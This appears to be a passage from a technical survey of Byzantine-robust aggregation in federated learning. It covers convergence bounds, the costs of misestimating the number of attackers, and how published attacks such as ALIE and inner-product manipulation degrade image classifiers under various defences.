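Their proof also compares two federations. Suppose there are 200 clients and f = 48. In the first federation, all the clients are honest, which the assumptions allow because f is only an upper limit. The true loss is θ²/2 − 0.2θ, which has its minimum at θ = 0.2. Each client's gradient is θ − 5 with a probability of 4%, for instance when it draws a rare but informative example, and θ otherwise. The average gradient is θ − 0.2, which matches the gradient of the true loss, and the noise variance is 0.96.

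In the second federation, the true loss is θ²/2, with its minimum at 0, and 152 honest clients send θ in every round. The other 48 are Byzantine. In each round they draw a number from the same distribution as in the first federation, usually around eight, and that many of them send θ − 5 while the other Byzantine clients send θ.

A server that does not know who sent which gradient receives the same mixture in both federations, so its answer is at least 0.1 away from one of the two minima. The first federation could by chance produce more than 48 rare gradients in a round, which the attackers could not copy, but this is too unlikely to matter in practice. An error of 0.1 adds 0.005 to the loss, about a fiftieth of (f/n)σ²/μ, so the constant in the theorem is small, at least in this example.

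Such errors matter because they add up. Suppose the server's rule discards the rare gradients and returns θ. In the first federation, the result is then wrong by 0.2 in every round, which is small compared with the noise. With a step size of 0.1, a model that starts at the optimum, 0.2, moves only to 0.18 in the first round. But the error always has the same sign, whereas random errors would largely cancel out, so the model is at 0.07 after ten rounds and gradually approaches 0.

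In general, the model drifts until the slope of the loss balances the error, at a distance from the optimum equal to the error divided by μ. For an error of 0.2, reducing the curvature μ from 1 to 0.01 increases this distance from 0.2 to 20 and the excess loss from 0.02 to 2. This is why the bound contains 1/μ. Several of the most effective attacks on neural networks build up small errors over many rounds in the same way.

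A server can avoid the theorem's limit by keeping a record for each client. After 100 rounds of the first federation, every client has sent θ − 5 about four times. In the second, 152 clients have never sent it and 48 have sent it about 17 times each. Client momentum reveals this difference, because each client's running average is close to θ − 0.2 in the first federation, while in the second the averages form one group at θ and another near θ − 0.8. The theorem still covers centered clipping without client momentum, which uses history by starting from the previous round's combined update but is permutation-invariant.

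Keeping a record of each client's gradients helps only if the attackers control the same clients in every round. If they could control a different set of 48 clients each round, they would spread the false gradients evenly over all 200 records, and the server could again not tell the two federations apart. The lower bound of Karimireddy and colleagues would then apply to every algorithm, with or without memory.

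Some earlier guarantees allow the Byzantine clients to change from round to round, but they do not contradict this result. In the geometric-median method of Chen, Su and Xu, honest clients reuse all their stored data in every round, and an error remains that depends on the amount of data. Zeno relies on data that the server holds.

### What the robustness coefficient can promise

Allouah and colleagues showed that no rule has a κ below f/(n − 2f), but the proven coefficients of most rules in use are much larger. The upper bounds for these rules therefore give an error floor, of order κG²/(1 − κB²), that can be far above the lower bound for all algorithms. Either these upper bounds are too pessimistic or the rules can incur errors that large.

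In April 2026, Ruan and colleagues proved that nobody can improve the upper bounds by more than a constant factor using κ, G and B alone. Their construction needs only two clients, both honest. In its simplest version, with B = 0, the losses are θ²/2 + θ and θ²/2 − θ. The gradients are θ + 1 and θ − 1, and their spread is 1 for every θ. Their average is θ, so the honest optimum is 0.

Ruan and colleagues then designed an aggregation rule that computes the correct average and subtracts the largest error that κ allows, which is √κ times the square root of the spread. If κ is 0.25, the rule returns θ − 0.5 in every round. Training settles at θ = 0.5, where the squared gradient is 0.25, which equals κG². Client momentum does not help, because the rule can subtract the same error from the averaged gradients. A similar construction with noisy gradients gives a floor of order κσ²/(1 − κB²) for training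 without momentum.

Nobody would deploy this rule, which is built to err in the most damaging direction even though there are no attackers. Because f = 0, it also has to satisfy the κ inequality only for the full set of two clients, whereas a real rule has to satisfy it for every possible set of n − f honest clients. This simplification is legitimate because the upper bounds do not depend on n or f either, but it means that the theorem is about the definition of κ and not about any particular rule. For example, the median has a proven coefficient above 4, but it makes almost no error on updates that lie symmetrically around their average, and its errors need not point in the same direction in each round.

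Ruan and colleagues describe their lower bound as strictly stronger than that of Allouah and colleagues. It is larger when κ is well above f/(n − 2f), but it holds for one specially built rule, whereas the earlier bound holds for every algorithm. With 10% Byzantine clients and B = 0, the earlier bound proves that the squared gradient can stay at about 0.03 G² under any defence. The median has κ ≈ 5 in this setting, and the later bound proves that a rule with this κ can have an error floor of the order of 5 G². Where the median's error falls between these values depends on the data and the attack, which neither theorem covers.

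### Misjudging the number of Byzantine clients

These bounds assume that the operator knows f, but in practice the operator has to guess. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) found in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* that guessing too low can be far worse than guessing too high.

Suppose two of ten clients are Byzantine, but the operator assumes only one is and sets the trimmed mean to drop one value at each end. The eight honest clients send 0, and both attackers send 1,000. The server drops one 0 and one 1,000, and the remaining values average 125. The honest clients' spread is zero, so no finite κ can bound this error. The attackers can make the error as large as they like by sending larger numbers.

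Chen, Zhang and Huang turned this into a training run that diverges. Every honest client has the loss θ²/2, which is smallest at θ = 0. In round t, the attackers send a value that grows with t and with the current parameter. With ten clients, two attackers and a guess of one attacker, the parameter is at least t/8 after round t, so it is at least 100 after 800 rounds. This happens for every starting point and every constant step size. The median and the geometric median avoid it because they don't use the guess and tolerate any minority of attackers.

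If the guess is too high, the rule ignores honest clients. Let q be the guess, and suppose that q honest clients disagree with all the others, who are unanimous. A rule built to resist q Byzantine clients must side with the others. The smallest possible coefficient is therefore q/(n − f − q), where f is the true number, and on some problems the squared gradient cannot fall below

q·G²/(n − f − q)

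unless the model fails to move at all. In the simplest case, nobody is Byzantine, two of ten clients prefer 1, eight prefer 0, and the guess is 2. The honest optimum is 0.2, and the robust rule moves the model to 0. The squared gradient is 0.04, which is G²/4, as the formula predicts.

The table applies the formula to 20 clients.

| Guess | Floor if no client is Byzantine | Floor if two clients are |
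|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 G² | 0.13 G² |
| 3 | 0.18 G² | 0.20 G² |
| 5 | 0.33 G² | 0.38 G² |
| 7 | 0.54 G² | 0.64 G² |
| 9 | 0.82 G² | 1.00 G² |

The error added by overestimating the number of Byzantine clients rises smoothly here because the formula assumes B = 0. With B² = 4, guessing three Byzantine clients when there are two gives a coefficient of at best 0.2, and the upper bound gives a floor of 1.0 G². This is below the 1.5 G² for three actual attackers, but four times the floor for a correct guess.

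Operators who sample clients have to deliberately overestimate the number of attackers, because a random cohort may contain more than its share. In the earlier example with 20% Byzantine clients, the smallest permitted cohort of 57 had to tolerate 28 Byzantine clients, which meant a κ of at least 28 in the worst case. An average cohort of that size contains only about 11, for which the coefficient can be as low as 28/18, or about 1.6.

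Chen, Zhang and Huang call their bounds tight only up to a constant. Their best proven rule, Krum after nearest-neighbour mixing, has a coefficient κ of up to 84·q/(n − f − q), and their convergence theorem multiplies κ by 90. The proven error floor is therefore up to 7,560 times the lower bound. The formula is useful for seeing how the error changes with the guess, but not for predicting how large the error will be.

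They also trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with 16 clients, four of which sent random noise. The server used the trimmed mean. Random guessing gives 10% accuracy.

| Guess | Accuracy, very different data | Accuracy, similar data |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.2% | 9.9% |
| 3 | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| 4 (correct) | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 5 | 49.8% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.7% | 74.0% |

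When the clients' data differed strongly, the model learned almost nothing if the guess of the number of attackers was one too low. A guess that was three too high lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points with such data and by less than two when the data was similar, which fits a floor proportional to G². The attack was crude. The attackers sent independent noise, so all four of their values for a given parameter fell on the same side only about one time in eight. The model still failed, even though dropping three values at each end would have removed all the noise from the other seven eighths of the parameters if the noise was much larger than the honest updates.

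### What a positive floor permits

The ten-client example also shows what can happen when every assumption holds. Suppose clients 9 and 10 are Byzantine but behave normally, and the operator has correctly set f to 2. The losses are smooth and strongly convex, the gradients are exact, and the model starts at the honest optimum, 0.25.

Robust training then makes the model worse by moving the parameter from 0.25 to 0. The honest loss rises by a third, from 0.094 to 0.125, and the squared gradient rises from 0 to 0.0625. This final value equals κG² for the smallest possible κ, here one third, so the guarantee holds in every round. Further training leaves the model at 0.

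Plain averaging would have ended at 0.2, with a twenty-fifth of the excess loss. The robust rule's guarantee allows this because it only limits the rule's error and does not compare it with that of an undefended run. If clients 9 and 10 had sent −1,000 in every round, plain averaging would have ended at about 250, while the median would still have ended at 0 and the trimmed mean at about 0.33.

The loss of clients 1 and 2 rises from 0.28 to 0.5, while that of clients 3 to 8 falls from 0.03 to 0. The operator could not detect this harm by examining the messages afterwards, because they are identical to those of a run in which clients 1 and 2 were the attackers and the model was the best possible one.

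## Training runs without any attacker

In the ten-client example, robust training made the model worse although every client behaved normally. Attack-free runs show whether this also happens outside constructed examples. They are the simplest test of a defence because nobody has to guess what an attacker would do, and the defence only has to match plain averaging. Yin and colleagues wanted rules that lose only as much learning quality as attackers make unavoidable, so without attackers the rules should lose none. A loss of quality in an attack-free run therefore suggests that an assumption fails or that the tolerance the operator has built in reduces learning quality.

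### Noise that breaks the early assumptions

Karimireddy and colleagues gave three examples in which all clients are honest and draw their data from the same source, yet several rules fail.

In the simplest example, each of an odd number of clients sends +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true gradient is 0, and the plain average gets closer to it as more clients join. The median and Krum always return +1 or −1, however many clients there are. These errors tend to cancel over many rounds, but only if the two values are equally likely. If +1 has a probability of 51%, the true gradient is 0.02, while the median averages about 0.47 with 1,001 clients and 0.95 with 10,001. The median returns whichever value has the majority, so adding clients makes it less accurate here.

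Krum's theorem requires the true gradient to be longer than η·σ. Here σ is 1, and η is about 45 for 1,001 clients even with f = 0, so the condition fails by a wide margin. The median's theorem includes an error of order 1/s, where s is the number of examples behind each client's gradient. With s = 1, that term is as large as the error in the example, so the theorem is correct but gives no useful guarantee.

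The next example uses data from a skewed distribution with density 3/x⁴ for x ≥ 1, which has mean 1.5, variance 0.75 and median about 1.26. Suppose the loss on a sample x is (θ − x)²/2, so that the best model is θ = 1.5. With many clients and one sample each per round, plain averaging trains the model to 1.5, the median to 1.26, and a trimmed mean that drops a tenth of the values at each end to 1.34. More rounds or clients do not remove the errors of the median and trimmed mean. The variance is finite, as most later proofs require, but the average of x³ is infinite. The distribution therefore violates the bounded skewness assumed by the median's theorem, the thin tails assumed by the trimmed mean's, and the bounded higher moments assumed by Krum's.

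The most realistic example uses MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Karimireddy and colleagues made each digit half as common as the one before, so the two most common digits account for 75% of the images. They shuffled the images, divided them equally among 16 clients and used batches of one image. In a typical round, about eight clients send a gradient for the most common digit, four for the next and two for the third. The rarest digit appears about once in 64 rounds. Gradients for the same digit resemble each other, so the median, the geometric median and Krum return something close to the gradient for one of the two common digits. All three rules stopped at about 75% accuracy, having learned only those two digits. Centered clipping and the trimmed mean were not limited to 75%, because the rare gradients still influence their output.

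This experiment satisfies the assumption of identically distributed data but breaks the conditions on batch size, because with one image per batch the noise is much larger than the true gradient. Karimireddy and colleagues concluded that median-type rules may be good enough for standard image recognition with large batches, where the noise is nearly normal, but advised caution with small batches, imbalanced data and language tasks. They also proved that for some convex problems with bounded variance, plain averaging converges to the optimum while these three rules do not, however many clients there are.

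### What momentum repairs

Client momentum resembles a larger batch, so it should help with rare examples, though rarer examples need a larger β. With β = 0.9, momentum covers roughly a client's last ten images. In the imbalanced MNIST data, about 74% of clients would have seen the third most common digit in that span, but only 15% would have seen the sixth. With β = 0.99, which covers about a hundred images, the share for the sixth rises to 79%.

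Ruan and colleagues tested momentum in attack-free runs with 17 clients and a small network on ordinary MNIST. The aggregation rules were Krum, the trimmed mean, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median. To vary heterogeneity, they split the images with a Dirichlet distribution. A parameter of 0.1 gives most images of a digit to a few clients, while 10 gives every client a similar mix. They varied the noise by changing the batch size.

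| Clients' data | Batch size | Robust rules without momentum | Robust rules with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different (0.1) | 64 | Noticeably worse than averaging | Almost the same as without |
| Similar (10) | 1 | Much worse than averaging | About as good as averaging |
| Very different (0.1) | 1 | Worse than averaging | Better, but a gap remains |

Their error floors with and without momentum predict this pattern. They saw it again with a larger network on CIFAR-10, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5 and a batch size of four.

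### Clients with different data

Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023), in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, measured how large the remaining gap can be. They trained image classifiers with 20 clients, using a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1 for the runs where clients had very different data. The table shows test accuracy without any attacker; chance accuracy is 10%. Clients send one gradient per round except in the last column, where they take 50 local steps.

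| Rule | MNIST, similar data | MNIST, different data | CIFAR-10, similar data | CIFAR-10, different data | CIFAR-10, different data, local steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 97.1% | 96.7% | 82.4% | 81.2% | 63.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 97.1% | 96.7% | 82.1% | 81.0% | 63.0% |
| Centered clipping | 97.1% | 96.7% | 82.2% | 53.4% | 63.4% |
| Clustering | 97.1% | 96.8% | 81.8% | 79.4% | 61.5% |
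| Coordinate-wise median | 96.1% | 80.1% | 78.8% | 10.0% | 57.6% |
| Krum | 96.0% | 78.6% | 67.5% | 10.0% | 27.1% |
| Geometric median | 96.0% | 57.6% | 63.3% | 17.1% | 28.0% |

When clients held different data and sent single gradients, plain averaging reached 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while Krum and the median learned nothing. Li and colleagues suggested that distance-based rules tend to pick one update close to the others, which represents a varied population poorly. The median probably failed because most clients hold few or no images of any given class. Those clients push the model's score for that class down, and the few with many such images push it up. Averaging balances these effects, but the median follows the majority and pushes down the scores of all ten classes.

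Clustering sorts the updates into two groups by direction and averages the larger group. It has no convergence guarantee, yet it lost less than two points of accuracy where two rules with proofs fell to chance. The proofs still have some value, because attackers can defeat clustering by lengthening their updates without changing the direction. In this table, though, they are a poor guide to which rule trains well.

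On MNIST, when clients held different data, the geometric median reached 57.6% accuracy without an attacker and 93.7% when five of the 20 clients attacked by sending the honest average plus a small deviation. The attack helped because these updates were close to the honest average, which the median had missed on its own. The median's accuracy gap to plain averaging also shrank from 71 points to 6 when clients took 50 local steps. The FedRo bound gives no reason to expect this, because local steps reduce only the noise in that bound, and noise lowered the median's accuracy by less than four points when clients held similar data.

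Two rows need caution. Centered clipping reached only 53.4% in one setting without an attacker but 80.2% there under a mild attack, so chance differences between runs may be large. On MNIST, the trimmed mean matches plain averaging to two decimal places in all four settings, including the two with local steps, which would happen if the server trims f values at each end and f is 0. If so, the row does not show how much accuracy a trimmed mean loses when the operator has set it up to resist attackers.

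### The price of tolerating more clients

Yang, Shi and Li (2025) studied this loss of accuracy in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*. They measured a rule's error against the average of all n clients, assuming all are honest, and divided the squared error by the spread, as in the definition of κ. They proved that, for any rule that tolerates f Byzantine clients, this ratio is at least f/(n − f) in the worst case.

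This happens for the same reason that overestimating f does harm: the rule must follow n − f unanimous clients even when the f clients who disagree are honest. Chen, Zhang and Huang later found the same fraction as a special case of their formula for the effect of overestimating f.

Yang and colleagues showed that the trimmed mean attains this limit. With 20 clients and f = 2, its ratio is 0.11, far below the proven κ of 0.84 that covers attacks. The median is a trimmed mean that keeps only the middle, so for an odd number of clients its ratio is (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is 0.9 for 19 clients. The geometric median has a ratio of 1. Both of these rules therefore have close to the highest possible ratio, whether or not there are many attackers.

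The error carries over to training. Yang and colleagues proved that the squared gradient can remain at about f·G²/(n − f) for any step size. This floor rises gradually with f and stays below G², so on its own it does not imply a sudden collapse. But under (G, B)-dissimilarity, f/(n − f) can replace κ in the earlier bound for exact gradients. The trimmed mean then has a guarantee only if f/n is below 1/(1 + B²), even without an attacker. With B² = 4, the limit is 20% of the clients.

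Training can fail completely at this limit. Suppose five honest clients train one parameter. Three have a flat loss and send a gradient of 0, and two have the loss (θ − 10)²/2. The average gradient is 0.4·(θ − 10), and the spread is 1.5 times its square, so G is 0 and B² is 1.5. The limit is then 40%, or two clients out of five. A trimmed mean set to tolerate two Byzantine clients returns 0 at every θ, as does the median, so the model never moves. Plain averaging would take it to 10.

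Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 with no attackers. Plain averaging reached about 89% accuracy. When clients held very different data and the aggregation rule was set to tolerate seven Byzantine clients, accuracy fell to about 40% with MultiKrum and to 10%, which is chance, with the trimmed mean. Nearest-neighbour mixing before the trimmed mean restored accuracy to about 86%, but only when the operator set the mixing step for a single Byzantine client, which reduces the protection.

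### Heavy-tailed noise

The skewed distribution of Karimireddy and colleagues has a finite variance, but real gradient noise can be worse. If the density is 1.5/x^2.5 instead of 3/x⁴, the mean is 3 and the median 1.59, but the variance is infinite, so there is no finite σ² and the usual theorems do not apply. Noise like this, with fairly common extreme values, is called heavy-tailed.

Heavy-tailed gradient noise also harms plain averaging. Tao, Zhang and colleagues used it to train a classifier on CIFAR-10 with momentum and no Byzantine clients, and accuracy had sudden, severe drops. Nearest-neighbour mixing followed by the geometric median largely prevented them. Robust aggregation helped here, unlike in the results above, because one honest client with an extreme gradient affects the average much as an attacker would. However, robust rules still lost between 7 and 10 points of accuracy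 when the noise was heavy-tailed instead of light-tailed.

In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning under Heterogeneity and Heavy Tails* (2026), they replace the variance limit with a weaker one. For some h between 1 and 2, the average of the noise's length raised to the power h must be finite. The usual assumption is h = 2, and the density 1.5/x^2.5 satisfies the condition for any h below 1.5. Their method adds two steps to robust training with momentum:

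1. Each client shortens any gradient longer than a threshold λ before adding it to its momentum.
2. The server applies a robust rule to the momentums and moves the parameters a fixed distance η in the resulting direction, however long the combined vector is.

Clipping limits the damage from one extreme gradient but biases the result, because it discards part of the tail. The proof therefore lets the clipping threshold λ grow with the length of the run to shrink this bias. Because every step has the same length η, each round lowers the honest loss by at least η·‖g‖ − 2η·e − Lη²/2, where e is the distance between the combined momentum and the true gradient g.

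With high probability, and without constants and logarithms, the average length of the gradient over T rounds is at most

[(1 + √κ)^(1/(h−1)) · (1/n + √κ)/T]^((h−1)/(3h−2)) + √κ·G

The second term is the square root of the familiar floor, κG², so heavy tails do not raise it, but they do slow training. Halving the first term takes 16 times as many rounds if h is 2, 32 times if h is 1.5 and 256 times if h is 1.2. The bound also applies to a single run, whereas most earlier bounds describe an average over many runs, which can hide an occasional very bad one.

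The theorem relaxes one assumption but tightens another by requiring a fixed bound on the gradients at all parameter values, not only on their noise. It still uses the fixed bound G² on heterogeneity.

Tao and colleagues compared their method with a baseline that used only mixing and a robust rule. They trained a network with one hidden layer on ten clients, two of them Byzantine, that held very different data, and tested three rules and five attacks. On CIFAR-10, the best version of their method was between 3.6 and 6.9 points more accurate in every combination, for example 48.4% against 43.9%. The largest relative gain was from 17.6% to 24.6%. On MNIST the gains ranged from about 2 to 16 points. The baseline appears to lack both the fixed step length and the clipping, so the experiment does not show how much each contributes. When they varied the Byzantine share from 0 to 40%, clipping gave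 higher accuracy throughout, including when every client was honest.

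## Training runs with attackers that hide among honest updates

Robust rules easily defeat an attacker who sends −409 when honest clients send 2, 3 and 4. The attacks that have damaged these rules most since 2018 use updates that an honest client could plausibly have sent. None of the experiments with these attacks refuted a convergence theorem, because in each one either the run broke one of the theorem's assumptions or the damage stayed within the error the theorem allows.

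### One wrong parameter among a million

Krum selects updates based on their distance from one another, and *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) showed that it can select an update with a large error in a single parameter. Suppose a model has a million parameters and honest noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each. A typical honest update is then about 1,000 (the square root of a million) away from the honest average. A Byzantine update that matches the average in every parameter except one, where it is off by 900, is closer to the average than a typical honest update. If several Byzantine clients send this update, the distances between their copies are zero, and Krum selects it.

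The error in one parameter is now 900 times the normal noise. Because a neural network's loss is not convex, such an error can push the model into a region where training finds only useless models. The attack worked in tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without contradicting Krum's convergence proof, which guarantees only that the model reaches a region where the loss is almost flat. The loss there can still be high.

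The same paper proposed a defence called Bulyan. With 51 clients, 12 of them Byzantine, it works as follows:

1. The server runs Krum, sets the selected update aside and runs Krum again on the rest, until it has n − 2f = 27 updates.
2. For each parameter separately, it finds the median of the 27 values and averages the n − 4f = 3 values closest to it.

At most 12 of the 27 updates are Byzantine, so the median lies between honest values and the server drops a value that is off by 900. An attacker can then shift any one parameter only by about as much as the honest values vary. Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3, so it tolerates less than a quarter of the clients being Byzantine. It also discards most of the data, so the clients need larger batches to compensate.

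### Small shifts in every parameter

Bulyan limits the error in each parameter but not the total error. Shifting a million parameters by one standard deviation each moves the update by 1,000 standard deviations in Euclidean distance. Spectral filters address this weakness, which *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) uses to attack neural networks. Later papers call the attack ALIE. All the Byzantine clients send the same update, which is the honest average shifted by a modest amount in every parameter. Some honest updates are farther from the average, so trimming removes them first, and Krum favours the Byzantine updates because they are identical. If all clients draw their data from the same source, the Byzantine clients can estimate the average and standard deviation from their own data, without seeing honest updates.

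Baruch and colleagues first shifted the updates of all 51 clients, with no defence, to measure the effect on accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 59.6% to 28.4% with a shift of half a standard deviation and to 20.9% with a full one. They then had about 20% of the clients shift their updates by one standard deviation.

| Rule | Drop, relative to 59.6% | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 43% |
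| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

Krum kept selecting the Byzantine update, so its final accuracy was about the same as when every client's update was shifted. It lost a third of its accuracy even when only 5% of the clients attacked. Plain averaging did best because the honest clients diluted the shift to a fifth of its size. Bulyan did worse than the trimmed mean because its first stage can increase the attackers' share of the updates. With 12 Byzantine clients out of 51, their share can rise from 24% of all updates to 44% of the 27 that remain. A server still cannot rely on plain averaging, because a single Byzantine client can ruin it.

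This outcome is consistent with the theorems. Krum's robustness coefficient for 10 Byzantine clients out of 51 is about 7.9, which allows an error of up to 2.8 standard deviations in every round, and the attack caused an error of one standard deviation. Krum's original theorem doesn't rule out the outcome either, because it guarantees only that the gradient's length falls to about 20 times the noise.

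ALIE does damage because its shift points in nearly the same direction round after round. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) measured an average cosine of 0.94 between shifts in consecutive rounds. It also reports that a model trained with the trimmed mean converged normally when the shift's sign was reversed in every other round. The lower bound for rules without memory relies on this kind of drift.

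### Updates that point uphill

An aggregation rule's output can be close to the honest average and still move the model in the wrong direction. Suppose three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two Byzantine clients send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, which is only 0.2 from the honest average but has the opposite sign. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) uses this observation to build a family of attacks called inner-product manipulation, which make the inner product of the rule's output and the true gradient negative.

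Krum has the same problem with smaller values. In their example, six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, which average 0.217, and three Byzantine clients all send −0.1. The Byzantine value has a score of 0.0244 and the best honest value has a score of 0.0304. Krum picks the value with the lowest score, so it returns −0.1.

Xie and colleagues stressed that they were not claiming the earlier theorems were wrong. Krum's theorem guarantees an output that points in the right direction only if the gradient is longer than η·σ. Their example has nine clients, three of them Byzantine, so η is about 11, and the standard deviation σ is 0.2. The gradient would have to be longer than about 2.2, ten times its actual length, so the example violates the theorem's assumption.

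For the median, they proved that 12 Byzantine clients out of 25 can reverse the expected output when the true gradient in every parameter is below 0.29 standard deviations of the noise. The gradient always becomes that small as training approaches a stationary point. The median's theorem would require more than four clients per parameter, so it does not cover a neural network trained by 25 clients. The robustness coefficient applies, but it is 676 for 12 Byzantine clients out of 25, which allows an error up to 26 times the typical distance between an honest update and the average.

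Xie and colleagues tested both attacks on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, choosing a new random set of Byzantine clients each round and averaging ten runs. With 12 Byzantine clients, the median failed against reversed gradients of every size they tried, and it stopped making progress even when the attackers sent zeros. With 11 Byzantine clients, Krum failed against small reversed gradients but resisted large ones. Earlier tests had missed these failures because Blanchard and colleagues tested Krum against very large reversed gradients, and Yin and colleagues tested the median against clients with false labels, whose gradients probably lie on both sides of the honest ones.

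One proposed definition of robustness requires the expected inner product of the server's output and the true gradient to be nonnegative. But a server that always returns zero meets this definition and never updates the model.

Later attackers searched for the most damaging update instead of fixing its size in advance. Fang and colleagues did this first, followed by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr with two attacks called Min-Max and Min-Sum, which make the deviation as large as possible while keeping the update about as close to the honest ones as they are to each other. According to Özfatura and colleagues, these attacks showed that robust rules are considerably more vulnerable than ALIE had suggested. The Trapsetter attack in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) reduced accuracy by 8–10% more than the best earlier attacks. No attack can cause more error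 than a correct theorem allows, but each new one may come closer to that limit.

### Client momentum under attack

Client momentum became the main defense against ALIE because it reduces the noise that hides the attackers' updates. Karimireddy and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients. Five were Byzantine, except in the inner-product attack, where they used 11 to make the attack stronger. Without momentum, every robust rule, including their own centered clipping, lost a lot of accuracy under ALIE. Momentum generally improved all the rules, and with it centered clipping came close to the accuracy of training without attackers.

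Özfatura and colleagues repeated the test under similar conditions, with five Byzantine clients out of 25 and identically distributed data. The table gives the accuracy, averaged over five runs, under ALIE and under their own new attack. β is the momentum parameter, and the clipping radius is 1.

| Rule | ALIE, β = 0 | ALIE, β = 0.9 | ALIE, β = 0.99 | New attack, β = 0 | New attack, β = 0.9 | New attack, β = 0.99 |
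|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centered clipping | 36.9% | 80.1% | 84.6% | 22.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 49.6% | 71.8% | 82.9% | 60.7% | 61.9% | 65.9% |
| Geometric median | 31.9% | 32.3% | 72.3% | 37.8% | 43.3% | 52.6% |

Momentum more than doubled the accuracy of centered clipping against ALIE. The geometric median benefited from momentum only at β = 0.99, which fits the theory, since a larger β removes much more of the noise.

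Clients can also reduce noise through variance reduction, which corrects their gradients using earlier ones. *Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantines* (2022) compared this method with momentum in runs with 15 honest and five Byzantine clients. Both consistently beat training without either. Variance reduction did better against ALIE and the inner-product attack, while momentum did better against clients that reversed their gradients or trained on false labels. The better defence therefore depends on the attack, which the operator cannot know in advance.

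### The reference point of centered clipping

The new attack in the table, by Özfatura and colleagues, exploits the reference point used in centered clipping. Clipping limits how far each update can be from the previous round's combined update, which any client that knows the step size can calculate from the change in the model. ALIE and the inner-product attack place their updates around the current honest average, away from this reference point, so clipping pulls them toward it. The new attack places its updates close to the reference point, inside the clipping radius and at right angles to the recent direction of training. Clipping depends only on distance from the reference point, so it leaves these updates unchanged. The distorted result then becomes the reference point for the next round.

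With β = 0.99, the setting that Karimireddy and colleagues recommended, accuracy under centered clipping fell to 48.9%, compared with 82–86% under four older attacks. Momentum helps the attackers because it makes consecutive reference points similar, so the small pushes add up. A filter based on angles would not expose the attackers either, because at β = 0.9 the average cosine between an update and the reference point was 0.44 for attackers and 0.07 for honest clients.

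The original theorem on centered clipping covers at most 10% Byzantine clients, but this run had 20%. With two Byzantine clients out of 25, within the limit, accuracy at β = 0.99 was 79.6% under the new attack and 86.8% under ALIE. The theorem easily allows an accuracy loss of this size, since its constant of 4,000 permits an error about 18 times the typical distance between two honest updates.

The trimmed mean and the geometric median also lost accuracy, although they have no reference point and their coefficients cover 20% Byzantine clients. Özfatura and colleagues concluded from the training loss curves that the attack had led the models to saddle points. Every saddle point is a stationary point, so a guarantee about the gradient norm does not rule out this outcome.

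Their own defense processes the clients in groups and moves the reference point after each group, which makes that point hard to predict. In their tests, accuracy at β = 0.9 came close to the level reached without an attack. They did not prove that the method converges.

### Clients with different data

Most of these attackers hide in the differences between honest updates, and heterogeneous data adds differences that momentum cannot remove. In 2025, Ergisi and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, three of them Byzantine. They applied nearest-neighbour mixing before each established robust rule and adjusted the strength of ALIE and the inner-product attack to push the server's output as far as possible from the honest average. The table gives the lowest accuracy across five attacks, for runs with momentum and ten local steps. "Different data" means a Dirichlet parameter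 of 0.1.

| Rule | Similar data, worst attack | Different data, no attack | Different data, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10.0% | 69.9% | 10.0% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.6% | 76.9% | 15.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 80.6% | 77.0% | 11.3% |
| Geometric median | 80.8% | 76.7% | 12.1% |
| Krum | 79.9% | 70.1% | 18.8% |
| Centered clipping | 37.8% | 76.5% | 25.5% |
| ProDiGy | 80.1% | 66.2% | 46.7% |

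Mixing and momentum protected four of the established rules well when clients had similar data. With different data, accuracy fell to between 11% and 26% under all four, and ALIE was always the worst attack. The proofs provide almost no guarantee in this second setting. With three Byzantine clients out of ten, the proven coefficient κ after mixing is about 30 for the trimmed mean and 45 for the median. The convergence bound requires κB² to be below 1, so B² would have to be below about 0.03, which is hardly realistic for clients with such different data.

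Ergisi and colleagues designed ProDiGy, a rule that gives less weight to clients whose nearest neighbours are suspiciously similar, because colluding attackers often send nearly identical updates. ProDiGy has no convergence proof yet, but it held up much better than the rules that have one. It is weak against the simplest attack tested, in which each Byzantine client reverses its own gradient. Under that attack it reached 46.7% accuracy, while plain averaging reached 64.0%.

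Plain averaging also beat the defences against reversed gradients on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters from thousands of writers. With 100 clients, 30 of them Byzantine, it reached 87.3% accuracy, while the defences reached between 79% and 83%. If 30% of equally long gradients are reversed, their average still points the right way, at 40% of the length it would have without attackers. A defence may instead discard an honest client with unusual data and keep an attacker. But plain averaging's accuracy fell to 3% in its worst case, an inner-product attack with large values.

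ALIE and the inner-product attack, both from 2019, were designed on the assumption that clients hold similar data. In 2025, *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity* recalibrated them to the larger variance of heterogeneous updates and found that they often did more damage than Min-Max and Min-Sum. Tests that use the original settings may therefore underestimate the danger to federations with heterogeneous data, which most need a defence.

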